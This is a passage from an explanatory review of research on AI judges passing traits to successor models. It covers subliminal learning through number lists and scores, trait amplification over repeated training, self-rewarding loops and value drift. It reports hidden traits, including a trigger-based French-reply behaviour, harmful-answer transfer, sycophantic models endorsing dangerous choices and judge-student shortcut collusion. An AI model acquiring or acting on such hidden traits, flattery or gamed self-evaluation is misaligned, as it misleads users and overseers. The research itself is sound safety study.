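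Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

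The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so the test ranks models poorly. Still, strength on general tests evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

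Some of the models' errors follow a pattern. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for, and the models paid too much attention to how closely it did so, although their instructions told them not to. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. If such a judge trained a student to write proposals, the student would probably learn to stick to the question at the expense of better ideas.

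One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but the other models showed no consistent gain.

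Models do much better when they can test their ideas by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate coding model ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide. The two tests measure different skills, and a model in TasteVal can learn from a failed experiment, while a judge of proposals gets no feedback on its mistakes.

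Contradictions can reveal some errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. Depending on the setup, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that the models' written verdicts shared. It misses cases where both judges reject the true claim and accept the false one, and training judges to be consistent makes those cases a larger share of the remaining shared errors.

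A similar check works on research proposals. Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals and found that some models' preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points, which is a fault whichever proposal is better. But swapping the order doesn't reveal whether a judge overrates proposals for sticking to the question, because it can do that in either order. The researchers' own preferences exposed that error.

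## Whether a judge's preferences pass through data that shows no trace of them

If a judge taught a student to stick too closely to the question, a reader could see the habit in the student's proposals. A preference can also pass through training data even when no reader would find it there. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper with that title, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

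In their main experiment, which had no judge, Cloud and colleagues told a language model (the teacher) that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model (the student) on the rest. Nobody had told the student about owls, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists from a cat-loving version of Qwen2.5-7B, and one student named the cat 87% of the time. According to Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Cloud and colleagues had other AI models examine the teacher's output, and none of their methods could identify the animal.

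### Why number lists can carry a preference

A model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a change that makes it fonder of owls also slightly changes the numbers it picks. Take an invented model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 1:

owl score = 2a + b

next number = a + 3b

To give the teacher a preference for owls, its developers raise a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. Its owl score rises from 3 to 3.5, and its next number changes from 4 to 4.5. A student with the original weights then trains to write 4.5. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the number, so a rises by 0.05 and b by 0.15, which gives 1.05 + 3 × 1.15 = 4.5. Training on this single number also raises the student's owl score by 2 × 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.25, half of the teacher's increase.

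Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theorem, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, provided that both started from the same weights and some other conditions hold. For a small step, the core of the argument is

student's change × teacher's change, summed over the weights ∝ (change in the teacher's output)²

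In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the right side is 0.5² / 10 = 0.025. A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about.

The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, because the same weights have different effects in a different model. If the student's owl score were 2a − b, for example, the same training on numbers would lower it by 0.05. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the original experiments, the preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not between different models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

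Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the lists carry accidental connections of this kind or faint learned associations, such as cats having nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out learned associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model.

The change inside the student can be fairly simple. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal adds a roughly constant pattern to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns a similar one. Undoing it removed more than half of the student's new preference. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the pattern directly didn't make the model prefer the animal, and those preferences didn't pass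 through number lists either.

More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student was trained only to match the teacher's predictions for number lists, but then replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none of those with male names.

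These students all fell short of their teachers, and the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none when the trait was a claim such as "AI is superior to humans". *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference that resembles the teacher's without matching it, which a developer could miss by testing only for the teacher's exact preference.

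### A judge that only chooses

In these experiments the teacher writes everything the student learns from. A judge that only chooses between answers has much less room to pass anything on. Logit-linear selection, a method that Feng and colleagues tested, falls between the two. It starts with existing pairs of answers, each marked with the better one, and keeps the pairs that best fit the taste of an owl-loving model:

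fit = (log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the rejected one, with the owl instruction) − (the same difference without the instruction)

A student then trains on the selected pairs with DPO. Some of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, so the owl-loving model wrote none of the text. In several settings the students still began putting owls in their stories.

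Magistrali and colleagues had the student write the text itself. The judge and the student were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge's instructions told it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each prompt, the student's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring number lists formed the training pair, where

score = log-probability of the list with the cat instruction − log-probability with a neutral instruction

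If a list has a log-probability of −40.0 with the cat instruction and −40.5 without it, the score is 0.5, so the instruction made the list about 1.65 times as likely.

The researchers also trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the choices pass on a love of cats, the normal student should like cats more than a control student whose judge had no favourite animal, and the swapped student should like them less. The table gives the change in preference relative to the control. The paper doesn't state the units, which are probably percentage points.

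| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's favourites | +0.90 | +1.98 | +1.04 |
| Fine-tuning, labels swapped | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| DPO on the judge's choices | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |
| DPO, labels swapped | −7.87 | −3.73 | −1.07 |
| For comparison: an animal-loving teacher writes the lists | +6.52 | +1.40 | +4.64 |

All twelve results involving a judge are in the expected direction. With DPO, the judge's choices shifted the student nearly as much as a teacher's own lists did for cats, and much more for lions, but they had almost no effect for pandas. The paper's margins of error account only for variation across its 50 test questions, not across repeated training runs, so effects as small as those for pandas could be due to chance.

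Magistrali and colleagues then ran a second round, in which each trained student wrote new lists for the same judge. The effect strengthened with fine-tuning but not with DPO, although according to the paper's abstract it strengthens over successive rounds. The next table shows the gap between the normal and the swapped student.

| Training | Round | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1st | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
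| Fine-tuning | 2nd | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| DPO | 1st | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| DPO | 2nd | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |

Even the growth under fine-tuning looks like it will level off. For cats, the gap grew by 1.22 in the first round and by 0.70 in the second, so r in the earlier formula is 0.70 / 1.22 = 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.65 for lions and 0.42 for pandas. If those rates held, the gaps would settle at between 1.7 and 2.8 times their first-round size, though experiments with many rounds would test this better than two rounds can.

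### A judge that only scores

Reinforcement learning also keeps the judge's writing out of training, but it lets the judge influence the student again after every update. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in which the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each word by the probability the teacher would have given it. The teachers were versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to give harmful answers about medicine or sport. On average, they gave harmful answers 83% of the time. The students started from the ordinary model, which gave harmful answers 7% of the time, and trained on harmless everyday prompts.

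Students that imitated the teachers' harmless answers gave harmful ones 58% of the time. Students that wrote their own text and received only the teachers' probabilities did so 67% of the time. With a different model, the researchers deleted the student's own harmful answers before each update, and the student still became just as harmful. Training on maths problems instead of everyday prompts led to a much lower harmful rate, about 25%.

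Kim and Choi tested a judge that gives one number for the whole answer, rather than one for every word as the teacher in that method does. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's own starting model, made to prefer one animal by either an instruction or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. The student trained for 80 steps with the standard eight answers per prompt.

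Training on such scores changes a student in ways unrelated to animals. The student learns the format, for instance, and drifts toward typical lists. To separate out the effect of the animal, Kim and Choi gave each student a twin with the same starting weights and prompts, whose judge loved a different animal. For elephants and tigers, the measure is

transfer = ½ × (change in the elephant student's margin − change in the tiger student's margin)

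where a student's margin is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 test items. Suppose the margin rises by 0.30 in the student with the elephant-loving judge and by 0.20 in its twin. Both students have moved toward elephants, but the transfer is only 0.05, because the rest would have happened under either judge.

Kim and Choi combined two student models, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals to make 48 settings. They excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists even before training. In 17 of the other 46, the preference passed to the student at a 5% false-discovery rate, so no more than about one in twenty of those findings should be a false alarm. The student shifted toward the judge's preference in all 17, six of which used only numbers. The other 29 settings had between 8 and 28 pairs of twins each,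 so a small effect could have gone undetected.

Kim and Choi also tested the cause directly. During training, they scored each list with both judges and split the scores into a shared part and a part that depended on the judge's favorite animal. If the elephant-loving judge gives a list −40 and the tiger-loving judge gives it −42, the shared part is −41, and the animal-dependent part is +1 for one twin and −1 for the other. When both twins trained on the shared part alone, the transfer disappeared in both settings they tried, although the students changed about as much overall as before. This is good evidence that the small difference between the judges' scores carries the preference.

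### How little reaches the student's answers

The effects are tiny. Transfer ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08 across the 17 settings. At a transfer of 0.035, the odds of "elephant" over "tiger" are about 7% higher in one twin than in the other. If the twin with the lower odds chose each name half the time, the other would choose "elephant" slightly less than 52% of the time.

Kim and Choi describe four stages, and the preference can be lost at any of them:

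1. **Emission.** The judge's animal has to affect its scores. It did so in 45 of the 46 settings, through odd surface features. Judges of invented words favoured words that shared letters with the animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal.
2. **Absorption.** Making the favoured lists more likely has to push up the student's preference for the animal as well, as in the example with two weights.
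3. **Transfer.** The pushes have to add up over the 80 steps. They may not, because the student's lists change as it learns, and a push can reverse.
4. **Behaviour.** The change has to reach the answers that the student gives.

Very little of the judge's preference got through the last stage. In the twelve settings where Kim and Choi analysed sampled answers to test this, they found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, one of about half a percentage point and the other of just under one percentage point. With twelve settings tested, even the clearer of these shifts could easily be chance, and one of the two was not in a setting where transfer had been established.

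It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from the judge's preference. A judge told that it hated an animal mostly favored large or small numbers just as it did when told that it loved the animal. In six settings, the preference passed in five when the judge loved the animal, in three when it hated the animal and in two when it had only read about it. When both judges' instructions named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, the signal in the scores fell to a fifth or less. Much of the signal therefore came from having the animal's name in the instructions. A real judge's quirks usually come from its training, and judges that acquired their preference through fine-tuning passed it on in eight of the 17 settings. But when Kim and Choi fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals equally often, three settings that had worked before no longer did.

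The next experiments used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers and compared each with a judge that liked polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. There were twelve settings, each with 40 pairs of twins. By the end of training, the student's preference had clearly moved toward the judge's taste in four settings and away from it in two. The largest effect came from a judge that liked harshness and scored invented words. Its Qwen student became more likely than its twin to describe itself as harsh. A judge that liked rudeness also moved a Qwen student's answers toward its own taste when the student wrote invented words, most clearly partway through training.

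Kim and Choi call this a safety risk because nobody asked for these traits and the training text shows no sign of them. But the test measured only how likely the student was to describe its own manner in a certain way, not whether it was rude to a user, and the choices implied by those probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. Developers can check the first two stages before training. In these twelve settings, the three with the weakest match between the judge's scores and the student's preference were the ones in which nothing passed.

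### Whether the fine-tuning method creates the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the original effect is an artifact of one training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank limits how many independent directions the add-on can use. Nief and colleagues found that a preference passed through number lists most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training.

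Feng and colleagues attributed the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With the rate tuned for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. The student that named the cat 87% of the time had a rank-1 add-on. When the researchers trained the whole model on the same 25,800 lists, it named the cat only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 different lists the preference transferred strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, although it may require far more data without it.

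Another finding by Nief and colleagues is still a reason for caution. They trained a Qwen model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's usual opening instruction. When the test included the same instruction, the model named the wolf up to 50% of the time. Without it, the model did so about 13% of the time, not far above the 9% before training. A developer could therefore test a student in one context, find nothing, and release it into another where the preference appears.

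Keeping the student close to its starting point doesn't prevent the effect either. Feng and colleagues found that doing so usually strengthened the effect, perhaps because learning a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. DPO has a setting that keeps the student near its original behaviour, and raising it fourfold increased the transfer from selected pairs.

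### Judges from other model families

Using a different model as the judge works better at preventing transfer. Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with the Llama judge scoring the Qwen student and vice versa. The judges' scores still reflected their favourite animal, but none of the 46 settings showed established transfer. Neither did any of the 16 combinations with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. The new judges expressed their preference through different lists, which didn't push the student toward the animal. Pooled over all settings, the effect was clearly stronger with the student's own model as judge than with one from the other family.

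Tang and colleagues tested which part of being "the same model" matters. They used small models whose pretraining differed in known ways and returned to the original method, in which a teacher writes number lists. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they counted how many students had a stronger preference than every control student, whose lists came from a teacher with no favourite animal.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
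|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights, text in a different order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is usually small when they don't. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from training the student for so long that its general ability suffered. Swapping teacher and student sometimes changed the effect a great deal, and some versions of a model passed on preferences well but hardly picked them up.

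When Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and the teacher supply its full set of next-word probabilities, the preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This doesn't contradict Kim and Choi's result, because those probabilities include one for the animal's name. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names stopped almost all the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. A single score per answer doesn't give the student such direct information about the name.

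Preferences pass between model families more easily when the training text has meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this can happen when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In one experiment, teachers that strongly favored a particular country or religion answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to that preference. Students from other families still acquired it. But Feng and colleagues report that later studies found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text and that people and AI judges could often spot them, which makes it closer to an ordinary quirk than to a hidden one.

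A judge's hidden preferences are most likely to pass to a successor that starts from the same pretrained model as the judge, as an updated version might. If the developer pretrains the successor from scratch, most of those preferences should be lost. Choosing a judge from another model family is therefore a better defence against hidden preferences than against blind spots, since Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families hardly reduced shared errors.

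### Judges that give a written verdict

Magistrali and colleagues, and Kim and Choi, inferred their judges' preferences from the probabilities the judges gave to each list, not from stated opinions. Many AI judges instead read the answers and write a verdict.

Magistrali and colleagues tried something close to this. They showed the judge two number lists, asked which one better matched its "inner preferences", and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. When the judge was again an ordinary model told to love an animal, the effect was reversed. On all 50 cat questions, the student trained on the judge's choices liked cats less than the student trained on the swapped labels did. The student trained on the judge's choices showed the stronger preference on only 12% of questions for lions and 34% for pandas. Results for lions and pandas were better when the judge's love of the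 animal came from earlier training, reaching 84% and 62% when the judge was also given the instruction. The method still failed for cats.

A written verdict may be too coarse to carry such a faint signal. Kim and Choi found that replacing the judge's exact scores with a ranking from best to worst left the transfer intact in two settings, so the order alone can be enough. But a judge that marks meaningless lists out of ten would probably give many of them the same mark, and under the group-of-eight recipe the student learns nothing from a group with identical marks.

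## Whether inherited traits grow over repeated rounds

The experiments on hidden preferences stopped after one or two rounds, too few to tell lasting growth from a brief rise. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tracked more visible traits through much longer chains of language models. An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect.

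### Seven traits passed down a line

Roe and colleagues chose seven traits: bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice. A model with the luck trait told a user who was short of time to focus on "the one task that glows".

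To start a line of models, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small set of examples of one trait. This seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the ordinary model on its answers. That second model wrote the answers for the third, and so on, with only text passing from one model to the next.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and separately for coherence. A run counted as amplification if any model from the fourth cycle onward scored at least 15 points above the seed model. This threshold keeps random variation from being counted as growth, but it misses slow growth. A trait that gained 2 points per cycle would be up 12 points after six cycles and still count as stable.

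Under this kind of imitation, traits mostly held steady or faded. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in longer runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Growth was erratic when it occurred. The luck trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later model trained on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it was almost gone by the sixth cycle.

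The researchers also tried free-form documents in place of chat answers, to imitate how AI-written web pages enter pretraining data. They tested three traits on four models. Of 270 runs, 12 amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for gloom about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest examples, the trait grew when each model trained on 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50.

Chance probably explains much of this growth. A batch of 30 documents can easily show a trait more strongly than the model that wrote it usually does, and the next model learns from that batch. Larger batches average out this random variation. The same sampling error drives model collapse, but here it occasionally strengthens a trait.

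Reruns support this reading. Roe and colleagues repeated some of the chat cases that had amplified, using the same seed models but new random choices afterwards. Of 170 reruns, 43 amplified again. The rate ranged by trait from none of 20 for luck to 20 of 30 for hopelessness. When the researchers also retrained the seed model, 1 of 170 amplified.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40. Because the threshold was so steep, a retrained seed model often didn't pick up the trait at all, which left nothing to grow.

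### Why preference training was different

The results changed when Roe and colleagues switched to DPO. In each cycle, they took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. They also continued training the latest model instead of starting from a fresh copy. Over a wide range of settings, bliss and luck grew strongly, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew.

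When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The exception was a setup with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, but its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

Imitation has a natural stopping point, because a student that already writes like its predecessor has nothing more to learn from it. DPO has no such point when the weights carry over. For each pair of answers, training reduces

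loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the increase in its log-probability since the start of the cycle, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Both gains are zero at the start of every cycle, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, no matter how blissful the model already is. Each cycle therefore starts by pushing the model further in the same direction.

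Suppose the original model is at 20 and each cycle adds 10 points to its starting level. If the weights carry over from one cycle to the next, the level rises to 30, 40 and then 50, which corresponds to r = 1 in the earlier formula. If every cycle restarts from the original model, each one ends at about 30.

Carried-over weights aren't enough without the preference, though. When the researchers kept training a single model on its own documents, they found no significant growth. The combination matters, and it also appears in other work. Roe and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who proved that under certain assumptions repeated training always strengthens a bias the model starts with, and who confirmed it with DPO and a bias about answer length. (The second round in Magistrali and colleagues' study went the other way, with growth under fine-tuning and none under DPO, but their preferences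 were much fainter.)

When a trait grew over repeated fine-tuning, the growth usually damaged the model. The luckiest model wrote little except emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this damage a natural shield, since a developer would notice that the model had become useless.

This protection is incomplete. Under DPO, coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs while the trait grew, although sentences became very short by the fourth cycle. The fine-tuned models that grew more sycophantic also remained fluent, and they praised users for maxing out their credit cards, stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. This is worrying because users and judges are more likely to reward flattery than strings of emojis.

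In the DPO experiment, the newest model's answer won every pair automatically, without a judge reading any of the answers. This is a fair imitation of users who always prefer the latest model. A real judge might start rejecting a trait once it became extreme, or might never have favoured it. The experiment shows how quickly the effects of a constant preference for "more of the same" can build up, but not whether AI judges have such a preference. The models also trained on at most about a thousand examples per cycle, with no human text mixed in.

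Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. Restarting from the original model is the safest way to do this, but it also discards the useful things the model learned in earlier rounds.

### Political lean in GPT-2

An earlier experiment did find that an inherited trait grew through imitation alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a replacement for every article, the next model trained on the replacements, and so on for ten generations. A classifier trained on real news labelled each article's political lean.

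Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Fine-tuning on the balanced set raised the share to 53.7%, and it climbed to 67.6% by the sixth generation before levelling off. By the fourth generation, one article from a left-leaning outlet about Donald Trump's difficulty in softening an immigration policy had become praise for "a man of action".

Keeping a tenth of the real articles in every round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% in the tenth generation, and keeping all earlier data brought it to 42.7%. In a second test, the researchers started from centrist articles only. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they again kept a tenth of the real articles. But these articles were centrist too, so they could hardly have pulled the model away from the centre, as outside data without that lean might have.

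The way GPT-2 wrote its articles may explain why its lean grew when most of the traits Roe and colleagues studied didn't. Wang and colleagues had the model choose the likeliest next word every time. If it gives "illegal" a 55% chance and "undocumented" a 45% chance, it will write "illegal" every time, and the next model will learn a near-certainty from a slight preference. If the model had instead picked words at random according to their probabilities, the next one would have seen roughly the original 55 to 45 split. Rerunning the experiment with random sampling would test this explanation.

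The measurements are also somewhat doubtful. Without real data, the text was largely incoherent by the tenth generation, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably.

Wang and colleagues argue that the growing political lean and the declining text quality have separate causes. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, changes in the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons they examined tracked the political lean, and 1,033 tracked text quality. Only 389 tracked both, close to the 364 expected by chance. In a 2025 version of the paper, they add simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error. A developer who has prevented model collapse can't assume that biases have stopped growing.

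### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the student becomes the next judge. A model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains on its own preferences, usually with a form of DPO. The resulting model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that report large gains from self-rewarding and offer the first mathematical guarantees for it. In their theory, a model's score for an answer is the log-probability it gives that answer. They prove that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in each round.

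But "error" here means that a model gives its most likely answer to a question a probability of one half or less, whether or not that answer is correct.

At one simple setting, the paper's ideal update squares the probability of each answer and then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and starts with 40% on Sydney, 35% on Canberra and 25% on Melbourne. The second row of the table shows what would happen if the starting model remained the judge.

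| Probability of "Sydney" | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new model becomes the judge | 40% | 46% | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| The starting model remains the judge | 40% | 46% | 52% | 58% | 62% |

By the second round, both models count as successes under the paper's definition, even though both are more wrong than before. The odds of the wrong answer, "Sydney", over "Canberra" grow by the same factor every round if the judge is fixed, but they square every round if the student replaces the judge, because each new judge is more confident in "Sydney" than the last.

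The same process would have made the model confident in Canberra if it had favoured that answer at the start. Self-rewarding can therefore improve a model whose most likely answers are mostly right, while making its remaining mistakes harder to correct. The blind spot grows in this example, but a judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it may behave differently from one that outputs a probability.

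*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model accepted more and more of its own answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Roe and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which models trained on their own output wrote more fluently but also came to prefer their own writing more strongly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a student that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shortcuts that satisfy both.

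A judge that never changes can also approve every step of a decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that a judge tests under a time limit. Suppose a program can solve 20 problems, but none within the limit. Each revision makes one solution fast enough and breaks one of the other slow ones. After ten revisions, the score the judge gives has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of problems the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 20 to 10. The paper recommends occasionally rerunning the test with a longer limit, which would expose the decline.

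Few researchers look for such failures, so it is hard to say how common they are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select it. Only 22% checked the results of at least two reruns of the whole process, so a reported gain could come from one lucky run. Of 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, four compared the earlier and later methods from the same starting point and with the same budget.

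### Keeping a changing judge honest

One way to stop a judge from learning its own mistakes is to take its training labels from another source. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained three models together for at least ten rounds. One wrote increasingly hard tasks, the second tried to solve them, and the third judged the solutions.

The judge learned from pairs of answers whose ranking the researchers fixed in advance, so its own scores never decided which answer was better. In some pairs, the solver's answer ranked above one by the task-writer, which had no training in solving tasks. In others, an answer that the models had assembled from smaller steps ranked above one the solver had written in a single attempt.

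The system kept improving for ten rounds, while two rival methods began to get worse after the second. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the changing judge. Their method beat the rivals by an average of 8 points on open-ended tasks and 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers.

These labels are usually right, but not always, and training on them could give the judge a new quirk. For example, an answer assembled from several parts will often be longer than one written in a single attempt, so the judge might learn to reward length. The solver and judge were also separate models from different families, and the solver never took over as judge, so the experiment can't show how a trait would pass back and forth between the roles.

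No published experiment seems to have given a judge a known trait and then tracked that trait through several students, each of which became the next judge. Self-rewarding studies use this kind of loop, but they mostly measure the quality of answers. Roe and colleagues measured traits but did not include a judge. An experiment that combined the two would be fairly simple. It would give a model one of the seven traits, have each model choose between its successor's answers, and compare the result with a series of models in which the first judge makes every choice.

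*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles repeated successor training in one respect. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Each model tested its new version and decided whether to keep it. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing among the values stated in the prompts.

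Both Claude models ended every run by saying they had nothing left to improve, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions. Long after its stated values had settled, the model still tended to elaborate, adding material such as frameworks for calming a crisis. However, the underlying weights never changed, so essentially the same model judged every version. A model whose prompt praises honesty also may not be honest.

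### Values across product releases

Commercial models are released in successive generations, but outsiders can't tell how much each model helped to train the next. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 survey-style questions and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, answers from later generations clustered more tightly than those from the earliest ones, and the centre of the cluster moved from one release to the next.

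For GPT, that comparison begins with GPT-2, which was not trained as an assistant, so the change since then may come more from the assistant training of later models than from any inheritance. Among OpenAI's later models, the figures follow no steady trend.

| Model | Distance from the average person's values | Spread of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.12 |
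| GPT-4.1 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

If each model had exaggerated its predecessor's values, the distance should have kept growing. It stayed about the same, and GPT-5's answers were more varied than GPT-3.5-turbo's. This is weak evidence against runaway growth, since developers may have corrected some of the drift and a ten-part profile of values would miss most quirks. The study also doesn't link any of the shifts to AI judges. Zhang and colleagues think that pretraining text and training on human feedback probably explain the values the models ended up with.

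A feedback loop could also run through the people who use these models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models shape what users believe, and that users' writing then shapes later models. They found that the trend in the variety of users' ideas changed around the dates when OpenAI switched GPT versions. Variety declined consistently among GPT-4 users, but the trend for GPT-3.5 was unclear. The changes suggest that a new model can affect its users, but they don't show that users' writing affects later models.

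### OpenAI's goblins

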